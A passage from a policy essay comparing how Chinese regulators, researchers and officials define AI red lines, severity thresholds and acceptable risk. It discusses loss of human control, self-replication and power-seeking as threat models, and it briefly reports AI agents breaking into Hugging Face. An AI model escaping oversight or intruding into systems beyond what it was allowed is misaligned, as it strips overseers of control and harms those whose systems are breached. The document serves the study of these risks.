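Chinese regulators use numerical thresholds in older fields. China's 2007 rules on workplace accidents class an accident as "major" if it kills at least 10 people and "especially major" if it kills at least 30. These categories have similar names to the AI grades. The rules classify accidents that have already happened, so they set no limit on how likely an accident may be, but they would give TC260 a familiar way to define severity.

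### What other Chinese researchers measure

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which shares staff with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers a much wider range of risks than the framework does. Its *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety into 20 areas and 94 finer categories.

| Group | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental safety | 7 | Privacy, illegal use, false information, hate, sexual content, agents that ignore human intervention |
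| Extended safety | 5 | Robots, scientific research, manipulation, the environment, catastrophic and existential risks |
| Industrial safety | 8 | Healthcare, finance, education, law, government services |

They criticise earlier evaluations, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's, for concentrating on known dangers and giving too little attention to ones that may yet emerge. Their choice of risks is more informative because they weren't merely copying the laboratory's list. Even so, five of the future risks they single out as most important fall within the framework's red-line areas: biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of human control and self-replication. They also name physical interaction with robots, which the framework doesn't have as an area of its own.

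Tong and colleagues tested 22 models. Nearly all did well in fundamental and industrial safety but much worse in areas such as autonomous agents, scientific research and existential risks. The scores rank the models against each other but do not set a threshold for intolerable risk, so even the top-ranked model could be too dangerous to release.

Other Chinese researchers have tried to grade risks more systematically. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including the internet security specialist Fang Binxing, use AI and human experts to analyse real incidents. They then rate the risks of language models as high, medium or low using a modified form of DREAD, an American software security method that scores attacks on factors such as how much damage they do and how easily someone can repeat them. Chinese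 experts without Concordia AI's international role therefore borrow Western methods too, so borrowing alone is a poor reason to dismiss the framework as written for foreigners.

*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026) sorts safety problems into three levels by what can be proved about them in principle. At the first level, engineers can prove before release that a system is safe. At the second, they can discover that it is unsafe only after something goes wrong. At the third, they might not discover it even then. The paper places no current AI risk at the third level.

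On this approach, a system can be hard to prove safe and yet unlikely to cause harm. The paper proposes supervising such systems while they run, using human approval of important steps, isolation, the ability to undo actions, and ultimately a kill switch to protect civilisation. That implies some tolerance for systems whose safety nobody can prove in advance, as long as people can still stop them. The signatories in Shanghai wanted developers to demonstrate safety before deployment, and seem to have been less willing to accept that uncertainty.

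### Bottom-line thinking

Chinese officials often speak of "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case and setting a limit that nobody may cross. The idea resembles a red line but has its own history in Chinese policy. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, applies bottom-line thinking to AI in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*. The paper appeared in June 2025, a month before Framework 1.0, so the framework can't have influenced it, but it cites Western work on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom's warning about AI that improves itself faster than humans can control it.

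Weng compares an extreme AI accident to the Chernobyl disaster. He argues that ordinary risk management deals with how a danger develops and what harm it causes. He wants to add the characteristics of the AI system at the start and the effects on later generations at the end.

His most striking proposal is that designers should treat the worst case, in which AI escapes human control and society breaks down, as certain instead of as a statistically small chance. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a disaster that costs $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening. The safeguard is worth $100 million if judged by the average loss it prevents, but up to $100 billion if designers treat the disaster as certain.

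This reasoning would rule out almost every powerful AI system if it were applied to the decision to build one. Weng avoids that conclusion by using the reasoning to decide which safeguards a system needs. He wants physical cut-offs that work independently of the software, simple backup systems that can keep water and electricity running, and at least three technically different solutions for each point where a system might fail. He also wants developers to bear lifelong responsibility for extreme harm. He writes that planning for the worst isn't meant to restrict technological progress.

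He also wants his safety thresholds to be adjustable. He defines a threshold as the point up to which people can still control a particular AI system's risks. He argues that a fixed limit will either hold back development needlessly or fail when circumstances change. He would adjust the threshold using data from inside the system, from its surroundings and from past incidents, and require developers to explain each adjustment to outsiders. This is close to the framework's idea that a verdict depends on the deployment environment and on society's defences.

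The paper is one student's argument and doesn't commit the Party School to anything. Some of it is fanciful, such as the suggestion that a group of people should live completely apart from AI so that it can't learn how they think. The paper is still useful evidence because Weng, who had no connection with the framework, also arrived at firm limits, worst-case scenarios and thresholds that change with conditions.

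### Development, control and suspicion of foreign motives

Many Chinese experts and officials present safety as a condition of growth rather than a reason to slow it. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) describes placing a "safety core" inside a "development flywheel" in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The academy also leads the safety commitments that Chinese companies have signed.

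The case for this position is stronger than people who think mainly about catastrophe may expect, because China has an ageing population and a sluggish economy, and AI could help with both. Delaying AI therefore also harms people, such as patients who would have been diagnosed earlier. Someone who holds this view may agree with every red line and still want developers to go as far as possible before reaching one.

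Another group thinks good management can keep the danger within limits. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Wen similarly argues that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and that safeguards should rise and fall with the risks developers find. In a state television report that CNR republished, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

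This confidence may depend on how far people expect AI to advance. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond human ability. Ordinary supervision looks more adequate for a system about as clever as its supervisors than for one far cleverer. He also reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In the same month, Z.AI staff co-wrote the open-weight companion, which adopts a red line for loss of control. These aims are compatible if people approve and supervise each step, but a company very worried about self-improving AI would probably be slower to announce such a goal.

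Some of the disagreement is about foreign motives. The Straits Times reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Slowing development is a different proposal from setting a red line, but the two can look alike to a country that is behind. If every developer had to stop at today's level of capability, the United States would keep its lead in chips and closed models. Foreign experts who choose the tests could also set limits that Chinese models reach first.

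Chinese officials have other reasons for distrust. TC260 lists export controls and other restrictions on chips and software among the risks of AI, so it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a safety problem. In November 2026, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*. The article argues that most developing countries have little say in global AI rules. It also says that countries draw their ethical red lines in different places on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and data use, because rich Western countries start from individual rights while developing countries also stress the public interest and a fair chance to develop.

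These are good reasons to want a say in choosing the limits, but weaker reasons to reject them altogether. Red lines on outcomes would often restrict American companies first, because their models are usually the first to reach a new level of capability. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical computer systems. A shared red line on cyberattacks would protect China from that danger.

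### Which outcomes, how likely and for what benefit

These sources agree much more about which dangers matter than about how much risk to accept. The table compares the framework's areas with those in four other sources. For TC260, it combines versions 2.0 and 3.0 with the draft standard.

| Area | Beijing statement, 2024 | TC260 | Beijing Institute | *Qiushi* website, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
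| Cyber offence | Serious attacks that AI carries out alone | Automated attacks and attacks by agents | Help with hacking | Attacks on water and power systems |
| Biology and chemistry | Weapons of mass destruction | Knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Both, as major future risks | Not mentioned |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Only deception of designers and regulators | Influence on people's thinking | Manipulation | Deepfakes and manipulation of opinion |
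| Loss of control | Self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking | Loss of human control | Loss of control and self-replication | Goals that conflict with human expectations, and a threat to human survival |

A document can name a danger without calling it unacceptable. The evidence for a firm limit is strongest on loss of control, because China's leadership has adopted that limit. Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 uses almost the same words. For biological and chemical weapons, the scientists in Beijing set an explicit limit, while TC260 recommends measures such as removing dangerous material from training data. Agreement is weakest on persuasion, where Chinese officials also have political reasons to worry about content that wouldn't count as catastrophic under the framework.

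An article in *Qiushi* earlier that month had referred to human survival but didn't call for slower development. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest wording on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

The sources contain almost no Chinese estimates of how likely these outcomes are. For example, in a July 2026 commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) asks whether AI could escape human control. He quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that it will do so completely, and contrasts this with the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people consider the risk real, but he gives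 no figure of his own and quotes none from a Chinese expert.

He then writes that the answer is to speed up governance while development continues, and certainly not to refuse to develop AI. If he believed Hinton's figure and thought governance could do little to lower it, he would be accepting at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. More likely, he either doubts the figure or expects governance to lower it. The commentary doesn't make clear which, so readers can't tell how much risk he would tolerate.

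The sources are equally vague about benefits. TC260 puts development first and Weng wants no limit on progress, but neither explains how large a benefit would justify a given risk. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine but add a 0.01% yearly chance of an accident that kills ten million people. Two people who support all the framework's red lines could still disagree about whether to release it. Someone who compares averages would release the model, because the accident would kill an average of 1,000 people a year. Someone who follows bottom-line thinking would first require safeguards against the accident, however unlikely it was.

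A survey of Chinese AI researchers could separate these positions, but none of these sources includes one. A useful survey would cover company engineers and university researchers as well as safety specialists, and would let them answer anonymously, since public statements may follow official policy. It would ask how likely they think each red-line outcome is with current safeguards, and what yearly chance of it they would accept in return for a stated benefit. It would also ask whether they would delay their employer's next model to reduce that chance, and for how long.
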